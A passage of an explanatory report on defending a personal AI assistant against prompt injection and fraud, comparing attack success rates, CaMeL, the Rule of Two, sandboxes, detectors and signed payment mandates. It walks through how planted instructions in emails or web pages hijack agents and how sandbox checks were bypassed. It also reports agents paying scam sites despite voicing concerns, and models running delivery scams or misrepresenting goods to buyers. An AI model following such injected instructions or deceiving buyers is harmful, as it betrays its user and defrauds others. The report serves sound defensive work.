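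According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, where the attacker types commands to the model, and 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, where the attacker hides commands in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure is more relevant to Ines, because strangers can email her but can't normally type into her chat with the assistant.

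Longer office tasks may give attackers more opportunities. The security vendor PromptArmor tests agents on jobs such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known test in which attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. A model that resists every attack in one company's test may therefore fail another's.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

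An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic's two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios and allowed the same 200 attempts, but Gray Swan had trained the second attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the success rate rose from 2.68 per cent of attempts with the first program to 90.93 per cent with the second. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first program but much less safe against the second.

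Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with every attempt. The 90.93 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate what would happen to a typical customer, but it does show that the earlier 2.68 per cent was not an upper limit.

Attackers are also much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt an attacker had got through in 78.6 per cent of cases. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent. In the coding test, the same model resisted all the attacks.

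No simple formula converts one of these figures into another. If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 17.8 per cent, that gives 86 per cent after ten attempts, which is higher than Opus 4.6's measured rate after 200. The difference presumably arises because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

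The same percentage can also measure different things. In the public competition, 8.5 per cent of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, also gives 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and 4.8 per cent for Opus 5. Since 4.8 per cent is Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, the Astra figure is probably the chance of at least one success in 15. If so, Astra did considerably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two models faced different attacks.

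Newer models can look worse because the test has changed. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent against Opus 4.5 in the browser without safeguards, using an automated attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. VentureBeat reported that the figure for the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5 per cent, but professional testers wrote those attacks and made ten attempts per scenario, so the two rates don't show which model is safer.

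A test can change while keeping the same name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan test as 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September report, it was 4.8 per cent. Between the two reports, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic started including answers from the older models that sometimes take over from Opus 5.

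This substitution makes it hard to tell which model a figure describes. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic's filters pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 produced 95 per cent of the valid responses, and none of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26 per cent figure therefore fairly describes the service a customer would get in that test, but it is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 itself performs.

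Comparisons between companies have further problems. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special safeguards, whereas other companies' models may have had theirs on. On the other hand, attacks designed for a particular model tend to work best on that model, so Anthropic now leaves out models that competitors had recently targeted. In the September comparison, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. The gap is large enough to suggest that Claude has a real advantage, but the exact size of that advantage is uncertain.

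A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that the test is out of date. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests, so it trained an AI system to find new attacks.

### What a low rate means for one user

The best agents have become much harder to hijack through hidden instructions (prompt injection). In June 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about a public challenge to hack an AI assistant in which 6,000 attempts had failed. Willison thought the big companies' training against these attacks was working, but still advised against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

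If one hostile email has a 0.1 per cent chance of hijacking Ines's assistant, she will probably be fine. But an attacker who sends it to 100,000 similar assistants can expect to hijack about 100 of them. If each has a card with €2,000 left on it, up to €200,000 is at risk.

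## Protecting an agent against hijacking

Training has made hijacking rare, but nobody can predict which hostile email will work. Whoever sets up Ines's assistant should therefore start with limits that hold even when an attacker controls the model's output, then add measures that make hijacking less likely. Most of these limits make the assistant somewhat less convenient for her, so it matters how much protection each one gives.

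### Less access, for less time

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. To book the train to Lyon, the assistant must search fares, pay a railway up to €120 and send one message to the client. It doesn't need the contracts folder, years of old mail or the ability to install add-ons. With full access, there are 35 routes from something the assistant reads to something it can do. If the assistant reads only Ines's instructions, web pages and tool results during the train task, and can only pay and send email, six routes are left.

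The gateway can enforce this with rules about each tool and the details of each request. For example, a rule might allow a payment only if the payee is a railway and the amount is at most €120. Ordinary code checks the rule before every call, so it makes no difference how persuasive a planted instruction is.

Ines won't write rules like this for every errand. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the task proceeds. A hijacked model might revise them in the attacker's favour, so Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether each revision narrows or widens the agent's access. Only revisions that widen it need approval.

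Most tests of such systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites figures from Progent's developers, in which Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

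Other teams got weaker results for Progent, though they were presenting rival systems. Attacks on Progent succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time in *SecureClaw* (2026) and 5.4 per cent of the time with one of the models in *Kairos* (2026). *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by letting an attacking program rewrite its planted instructions after seeing which ones worked. Against an older model, GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded in 52.4 per cent of cases with no defence and 7.7 per cent with Progent. That is still a large reduction for a defence that lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points.

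For many builders, a simpler version may be enough: a list of permitted tools, drafted by a model. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that such a list alone provides much of the benefit of the full version. The study replayed recorded runs, so it can't show how many tasks the list would stop an agent from completing in live use.

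Credentials should permit no more than the rules allow and last about as long as the task. Suppose the assistant does 20 tasks a day, one at a time, and each gets its own token, which expires after five minutes. A thief who copies the program's memory at a random moment will find a working token about 7 per cent of the time (100 minutes out of 1,440), and will have two and a half minutes on average to use it. A permanent password would work at any time. However, some services offer only broad permissions, such as access to a whole mailbox, and the gateway then has to enforce the narrower limits.

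Least privilege can't prevent misuse of access that the task needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted malicious tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. It attributed 14 of the failures it classified (78 per cent) to attacks that used the same type of action as the user's task. If Ines asks the assistant to pay a supplier, it must be able to make payments, and a rule about tools may not distinguish the real invoice from a forged one.

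### The Rule of Two

In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the company recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in one session, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

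A new session starts with an empty prompt. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable way to check them.

The rule is based on how a typical theft works. An attacker can use a spam email to steal Ines's private messages only if the assistant reads the email, opens the messages and sends something out. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack.

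Ines's assistant has all three properties, but the builder can divide its work:

| Session | Properties | What the assistant can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | A and B | Read any email and draft replies | Send anything without Ines |
| Research | A and C | Visit any website and fill in forms | Open her accounts or files |
| Payments and filing | B and C | Use her card and move her files | Read anything from unchecked senders |

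Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through. An assistant could search the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens Ines's files. An instruction planted on a website might still be in the prompt, but the assistant could not send the files out.

The main drawback is the number of approvals. If the assistant drafts 40 emails a day and Ines has to approve them all, she will probably soon stop reading them. Meta's version lets the agent write to trusted recipients without approval. If existing clients count as trusted and 30 of the 40 emails go to them, she has ten left to check. But a hijacked assistant could then send one client's contract to another.

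Meta's post reports no tests of the rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how the attack works. A session with only two of the properties can also still do some harm. The research session could sign Ines up for a subscription she doesn't want, and the mail session could give her a false summary of a client's message. Meta lists misinformation among the remaining risks, along with users who confirm a warning without reading it.

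Information can also move between sessions. If the mail session saves false bank details for a supplier from a stranger's email, and the payment session reads them, the email has influenced a payment even though each session has only two of the properties. The program needs to track where information came from after it leaves the original email.

### How CaMeL handles a planted instruction

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, protects an agent against hijacking within a single task. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

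Suppose Ines writes: "Send Paul the Marseille contract. His new address is in his last email." Paul's email includes a forwarded message in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send this contract, and all her others, to the attacker's address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works, and on Ines's request it would go like this:

1. The privileged model receives only her request. It writes a short program with four steps: fetch Paul's last email, get an address from it, fetch the Marseille contract, and send the contract to that address.
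2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag recording where the text came from. Each value also carries a record of who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and, in this example, falls for the attack. But the program asked it for one email address, so all it can return is the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores that address with a tag showing that it came from the email. The privileged model never sees the email, so the instruction to send the other contracts has no effect. The program still contains only one command to send a file.
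5. Before sending the contract, the interpreter checks a rule. In Ines's case, files may go only to addresses that she typed herself or that are in her address book. The attacker's address is neither, so the interpreter refuses, or shows her the address and asks.

CaMeL adds the step 5 check to the 2023 design. Without it, the plan would stay intact but the contract would go to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged that he had not known about this flaw in the original idea.

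The interpreter cannot detect that the address is the attacker's. The rule would also have stopped Paul's real new address if the quarantined model had returned it, because it came from the same email. Ines would then have to decide, preferably after phoning Paul. If Paul's address were already in her address book and she had asked the assistant to use it, the email could not have affected the choice of recipient.

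Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model running on Ines's laptop can do it, and the company that provides the planning model never sees her mail.

### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks vary widely. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That would be a small loss in exchange for a guarantee about what the agent can do.

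Later comparisons are much less favourable to CaMeL. In *SecureClaw*, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos*, 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40.4 per cent of ordinary tasks. Progent completed about twice as many in both comparisons. Both teams had their own systems to promote, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL, the most effective of ten defences overall, caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models.

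The design doesn't suit some tasks, however good the model is. If Ines says "do everything on the list my client sent", the steps are in a document that the planner isn't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES, a related system that plans one step at a time.

They also adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally looks before every click, but the planner has to write its whole plan without seeing the screen. The average plan therefore needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan dealt with situations that didn't arise. The best models kept up to 57 per cent of their normal performance.

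An attacker can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan includes closing a cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it and open a malicious site. The attacker only has to supply false information for a step already in the plan. CaMeL's rules can limit who receives an email, but they don't help much with clicks, because the same click might close a notice or buy a ticket.

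*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a smaller gap, in which a program's choice depends on secret data but the tags don't record this dependence because the program skipped the step that would have carried the tag. Each such leak reveals a single yes-or-no answer, which most systems of this kind tolerate.

The rules are a bigger problem for Ines, since someone has to write and update them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble with such policies himself. For a personal assistant, the provider should supply good default rules and let the user add exceptions.

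Newer designs try to reduce the lost work. The design by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the entire plan before any tool runs. If a plan would delete a folder without the required approval, the planner can repair the plan at the start, whereas CaMeL would detect the problem only when it reached the deletion.

Once an agent has read one untrusted document, a strict system may treat everything it does afterwards as untrusted and block the rest of the task. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by sending the document to a separate branch, which can return only an answer of a fixed form, such as a date or an amount. It completed between 64 and 91 per cent of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The system's own developers produced these results, using rules they chose.

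A builder can apply the principle without adopting any of these systems. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Ines could have one tool that reads invoices and returns only a supplier, an amount and a due date. The tool would be useless for other tasks, but an instruction planted in an invoice could change only those three values.

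### Isolating the machine and the network

Rules about tools are less useful when the tool runs code, because a single command can do almost anything. An agent that runs code needs a sandbox that restricts its access to both files and the network. Without file restrictions, it can damage files or alter the program that checks it, even if the network is closed, and with an open network it can send out whatever it is allowed to read.

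Singh and Srinivasa tested what a sandbox prevents and what drawbacks it has. They gave an agent small programming tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. The attacks used planted instructions to try to make the agent leak a secret, change a protected file or contact an unapproved service. They judged the outcome by what data had been received and which files had changed, because a log may record a blocked request even though the data got out another way.

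| Protection | Result of the attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with no network | No harm observed | 6 of 8 in a pilot, 12 of 24 in a larger test |
| Sandbox, plus an outside program that delivers approved requests | Some secrets went out to the approved service | Uploads worked again |
| The same, plus a check for lines copied from the secret file | Two attacks in the larger test got past the check | All |

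The closed sandbox lost only tasks that needed an upload. The outside program fixed this, but it checked only where a request was going. In the researchers' words, "destination authorization is not payload authorization". An attacker could still send a secret out by getting it into a message to an approved destination.

The researchers then tried releasing only reports that matched an agreed text exactly. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored such differences accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks, though the researchers ran it only four times. All the experiments used one small model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so the results show how these controls can fail but not how often.

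Restricting Ines's assistant to her mail provider's servers doesn't keep her contracts safe, because the assistant can still email them. The gateway also has to check recipients and attachments. Network isolation protects her better against a malicious program that tries to contact its author's server directly.

An agent that reads strangers' emails and runs code should be isolated by default. The security company Sophos notes that OpenClaw can sandbox tool calls in a separate container for each session, but only if the user opts in. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this is "not a perfect security boundary". Sophos also describes a tool called nono, which has the operating system block sensitive paths from the moment the agent starts and keeps credentials out of the agent program's memory. The model can't override these restrictions.

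### Trained resistance and detectors

None of these limits stops the model from treating false text as true. A planted sentence could make the assistant falsely tell Ines that a client has accepted her price, without any tool call breaking a rule. Preventing this kind of harm depends on the model itself resisting the planted text.

A builder can choose a model whose developer has trained it to ignore planted instructions. The builder can also add a detector, usually a smaller model, that scans emails and web pages before the main model reads them. Both are easy to adopt because Ines doesn't have to write rules or approve anything.

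Detectors miss some hostile emails and flag some harmless ones, and hostile emails are so rare that most flagged emails are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If Ines receives 3,000 emails a month and three are hostile, the detector would flag about 33, of which 30 would be harmless. If it deleted them all, she could lose a new client's first message. It is better to hold flagged emails for her, or let the assistant summarise them without access to any tools.

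In Ma and colleagues' tests, detectors did well against a fixed set of attacks but worse against adaptive attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, a detector called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28 per cent of the adaptive ones succeeded. With PIGuard or another detector, ProtectAI, the agent also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the detectors removed harmless text that it needed.

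Ines is also safer making a specific request, such as "pay the €94 phone bill", than an open-ended one, such as "deal with my post". Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do all the tasks on my list". For two more specific kinds of request, the rates were about 64 and 43 per cent. When the user has asked the agent to follow a document, a planted instruction can look like another item on the list, so a detector that searches for suspicious commands may miss it.

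### Can trained resistance be enough?

Researchers disagree about how far a builder can rely on training to make a model ignore planted instructions. If a model never followed them, Ines could give her assistant broad access and skip most of the approvals.

The best-known evidence against relying on it is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's rules). The defences included special prompts and extra training. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

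OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, argued in a June report that the vulnerability lies in how language models read text, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026). Willison argued in 2025 that blocking 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1 per cent.

Developers have responded by training their models against much stronger attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, explains that OpenAI rewarded its attacking model, GPT-Red, for successful attacks and other models for resisting them, so each side had to keep improving. OpenAI used some of its largest computing runs for this training. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

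OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against direct attacks one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, with no loss of general ability. Anthropic has made similar progress. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

These results answer part of the objection. Nasr and colleagues attacked particular defences from 2025 and earlier, and the developers have since trained on adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues' results also support training in one respect, because the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 even with no added defence. The choice of model can therefore matter more than any detector.

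But progress has been slower against instructions hidden in outside content. TechRepublic reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. Cross's October figure for GPT-6 Sol implies a failure rate of 2.87 per cent. If the two tests are comparable, the newer model failed only about a quarter less often.

Trained resistance can also weaken when the tasks change. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's. The attack success rate rose from 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo to 9.0 per cent on the new tasks. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that Progent and two other systems that restrict an agent's actions kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request, even against adaptive attacks.

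Training can make hijacking rare, but nobody has shown that it can prevent it entirely. Whether that is enough depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails reach Ines's assistant over several years, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 63 per cent. She could accept that risk if the assistant only sorts newsletters, but if it can send her clients' contracts to strangers, she also needs a rule that holds even if the model is hijacked.

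Combining imperfect defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a detector misses 20 per cent of attacks and the model would follow 2 per cent without the detector, multiplying gives a success rate of 0.4 per cent. But the attacks that get past the detector may be the best disguised, and so the most likely to fool the model too. In the worst case, the detector catches only attacks that the model would have ignored, and the success rate stays at 2 per cent. A rule about recipients fails for different reasons, so it adds more protection than another detector would.

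### Signed tools and checked memory

Trained resistance doesn't help against a malicious add-on such as the fake Postmark tool, but digital signatures and pinning do. A signature shows who published the software and that nobody has changed it since. With pinning, the agent program accepts only one exact version, which it recognises by a fingerprint calculated from the file.

Signature checks and version pinning would both have been useful in the Postmark case. If Ines had accepted only add-ons with Postmark's own signature, she could not have installed this one. If she had pinned an earlier version, the program would have refused the update that copied her messages. A signature from the add-on's actual author would not have helped, because the author could have signed the malicious version too.

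The builder should pin the tool's description as well as its code, since the description goes into the prompt. When either changes, the program should show what changed and keep the old version until someone approves the new one. This delays security fixes, and users like Ines can't read code. A good compromise is for the provider to review updates quickly on behalf of all its users.

Pinning doesn't work for a tool that runs on its developer's server, because the developer can change what it does without changing anything on Ines's computer. Such a tool should get only the data it needs for each request. Some risk remains even then, since a tool that sends email has to see the email.

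The assistant's saved notes need similar checks. The agent program should record where each note came from, when the assistant saved it and which task it belongs to. It can then treat notes differently:

- Instructions and preferences go into memory only if Ines typed or approved them.
- Facts from emails and web pages keep a label with their source, and the program never presents them to the model as instructions.
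- Changes to bank details, contacts or standing orders wait for her approval.

Notes from outside sources should also expire. With a seven-day limit, the planted note in the earlier example would reach the model 140 times instead of 600. The program should set the limit, and saving the same note again shouldn't extend it. Otherwise, a hijacked assistant could keep the note indefinitely.

The assistant has to preserve these labels when it rewrites its notes. If it condenses ten notes into one, the new note should get the least trusted label of the ten. Over time this could leave most of its memory untrusted, which is the problem APPA tries to solve for single tasks. Ines can make some of it trusted again by confirming facts she knows, such as a client's address. A plausible false fact could still be marked as trusted if she confirms it without checking.

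### When someone else owns the computer

None of these checks solves the hostile host problem, because whoever controls the computer can remove them.

Trusted hardware can reduce this risk. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which the computer's owner can't read or alter. The data there stays encrypted in memory while the program is using it. For Ines's assistant, it could work like this:

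1. The service loads the agent program into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. Ines's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that independent reviewers have published.
4. If they match, the phone sends her mail token over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

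A dishonest employee could no longer copy the token from the server's memory or quietly replace the program with one that has no spending limit. The replacement would have a different fingerprint, so the phone would not send it the token. Google has proposed running agents in such environments, and its cloud service already ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so a thief can't use them elsewhere.

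The fingerprint proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An agent inside the protected area will still read hostile emails, and if one hijacks the model, the hardware will protect the hijacked agent. The model also has to run in a protected area, or Ines's emails become readable as soon as the program sends them to the model. The owner of the computer can still switch it off or cut its connection, and users have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine.

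This is a lot of work for one freelancer's assistant, and Ines can't set it up herself. It makes more sense for a company that holds tokens for thousands of customers, as the supplier of the Drift chat agent did. Until her provider offers it, short-lived tokens and a card limit that her bank enforces will protect her better than a promise that nobody looks at the server.

### Defences for Ines's assistant

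The table assumes that the assistant runs as a web service and that the gateway enforces the rules outside the model.

| Access Ines grants | Main threat | Defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading her mailbox | An email contains planted instructions | A quarantined model without tools reads the mail; training and a detector reduce successful attacks | A false summary that she believes |
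| Sending email and files | The assistant sends contracts to a stranger | Files go only to addresses she typed or saved; she approves any others | She approves a bad address, or an attacker controls a client's mailbox |
| Her files | The assistant copies or damages them | Each task opens one project folder, inside a sandbox | That folder leaks through an approved channel |
| Her payment card | Planted text leads to a purchase | Rules on payee and amount, and a limit at the bank | A forged invoice that satisfies the rules |
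| Browsing the web | A page steers the assistant's clicks | A separate browser without her logins or files | Wrong information and unwanted sign-ups |
| Add-ons | An update contains malicious code | Signed and pinned versions | A flaw in an approved version, or a change on the developer's server |
| Saved notes | An instruction survives after she deletes the email | Source labels, approval for important changes, and expiry dates | A plausible false fact that she confirms |
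| Tokens held by the service | An employee or intruder copies them | Narrow, short-lived tokens and, where available, trusted hardware | Misuse before a token expires, or a flaw in the processor |

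## Protecting an agent against fraud

Someone can defraud Ines with a forged invoice without breaking any of the rules that protect her assistant against hijacking. Suppose she receives an email that seems to come from her print shop, with a €180 bill for last week's brochures and a new account number. When she tells the assistant to pay her outstanding bills, it uses the access she gave it for that purpose to send the money to a stranger.

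A hijacker changes what the agent is trying to do, usually through prompt injection, whereas a fraudster can leave the task alone and supply false information. Defences that separate instructions from data therefore don't stop fraud. Under CaMeL, for example, the quarantined model would read the amount and account number from a fraudulent invoice as planned, and only a rule about payees could block the payment.

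Fraud against agents takes several forms:

- **Fake shops.** Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, document a sponsored Google result for a television on wheels. It led to an imitation of the supermarket Aldi, with made-up trust seals and false warnings that stock was running out.
- **Listings written to sway agents.** A seller can add invented awards and reviews to a product description that few people will read but every shopping agent will.
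- **False invoices.** These work best when the victim expects a bill from the supposed sender.
- **Impostor agents.** A program can claim to act for Ines's client, or imitate a well-known shopping assistant to collect card details.

Browser warnings catch only some phishing sites. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five, and took 4.5 days on average to do so.

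### What sways a buying agent

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested false claims in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, questioned the sellers' agents and paid. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. Some sellers advertised fake awards, invented thousands of happy customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection.

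Fake awards and reviews drew more payments from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, and prompt injection often diverted all of the weaker models' payments to the dishonest seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fall for the same claims.

Every model tested also favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. A fraudster might therefore succeed just by replying before honest sellers do.

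The agent program can reduce this advantage by collecting three offers and only then showing them to the model, in random order. Collecting many more may not help. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Agents on real scam sites

Wu and colleagues tested newer models on 363 scam websites in 26 languages, which they rebuilt from reported cases. Each agent received an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and started on the scam site. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or entering a password. They also built 53 legitimate sites, where the agents completed 94 to 100 per cent of tasks.

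| Model | Deceived, all scams | Payment diversion | Goods that never arrive | Fake reviews and endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 12% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 17% | 27% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 25% | 36% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 29% | 33% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 39% | 49% | 28% |

Of these, payment diversion is the most similar to a false invoice. The agents went ahead with 28 per cent of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2 per cent of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

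The agents often noticed that something was wrong. In 220 of the 492 cases where an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, but paid it anyway. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97 per cent of the scams, including 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them.

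Deceived agents that had voiced a concern usually justified going ahead by pointing to the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. If Ines writes "book this flat, up to €600", she may mean only that she can afford €600, not that she accepts any terms the owner adds.

The test may understate the danger, because every site displayed a warning sign before the final step. The researchers had to add all or part of that sign to about half the sites. A real fake shop may show no warning sign until the goods fail to arrive. But several of the models are their makers' cheaper versions, and stronger ones may do better. The study also didn't compare the models with people, so it can't show whether Ines would do better herself.

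### Sellers that use agents too

AI also makes small frauds cheaper to run. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten models would run a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery. The instructions were ordinary and used no tricks to get round the models' rules. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, and each payment cost about 2.5 cents to obtain.

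The same model played both seller and buyer, and some of its buyers were meant to be gullible, so this rate doesn't measure how often real people would pay. The cost is more informative, because a fraudster who has to pay someone to chat with each victim may not bother with a €5 scam, but the scam becomes worthwhile at a few cents per success.

A seller's agent can also mislead buyers without anyone planning a fraud. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, they put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 per cent of these agents' agreed sales went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When they told the agents to exploit others, the figure rose to 33.4 per cent, and to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

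Under ordinary instructions, all five models also tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and they did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. If Ines lets her assistant sell her old camera, she could cheat a buyer herself. The gateway should close the listing as soon as the assistant accepts an offer, and compare its description with one she has approved.

### A warning and a second look

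The simplest remedy Wu and colleagues tested was to add a sentence to the user's request, warning the agent that some websites may be scams and telling it to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this lowered the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points. It also lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points, a loss that seems worth accepting for an assistant with a payment card. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

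The agent program could also ask a separate copy of the model whether a new seller's site is a scam before each first payment. Suppose two of every 100 new shops are fraudulent, and the check catches 97 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. It would flag about seven of the 100 shops, five of them honest, which is few enough for Ines to check herself. The models' false alarm rates in the study ranged from zero to 9 per cent, so the number of interruptions would depend on the model.

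Checking the same page again won't uncover information that was left out of it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash had permission to consult other websites in 100 runs, and neither ever did. The program should therefore do some checks itself, such as looking up the company in an official register and comparing an invoice's account number with the one on earlier invoices. Besides the payee and the amount, the gateway can check for recurring charges that Ines didn't ask for.

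### A signed record of what the user allowed

Payment companies are building protections that don't depend on the model's judgement. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. The seller uses a checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the payment use a payment mandate to see what it may pay.

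Suppose Ines wants a ticket to Lyon if the fare falls below €90 by Friday. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant drafts the conditions: this railway, this route, less than €90, by Friday.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows Ines the conditions and gets her signature. The signed mandates include the assistant's public key, which ties them to that assistant, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
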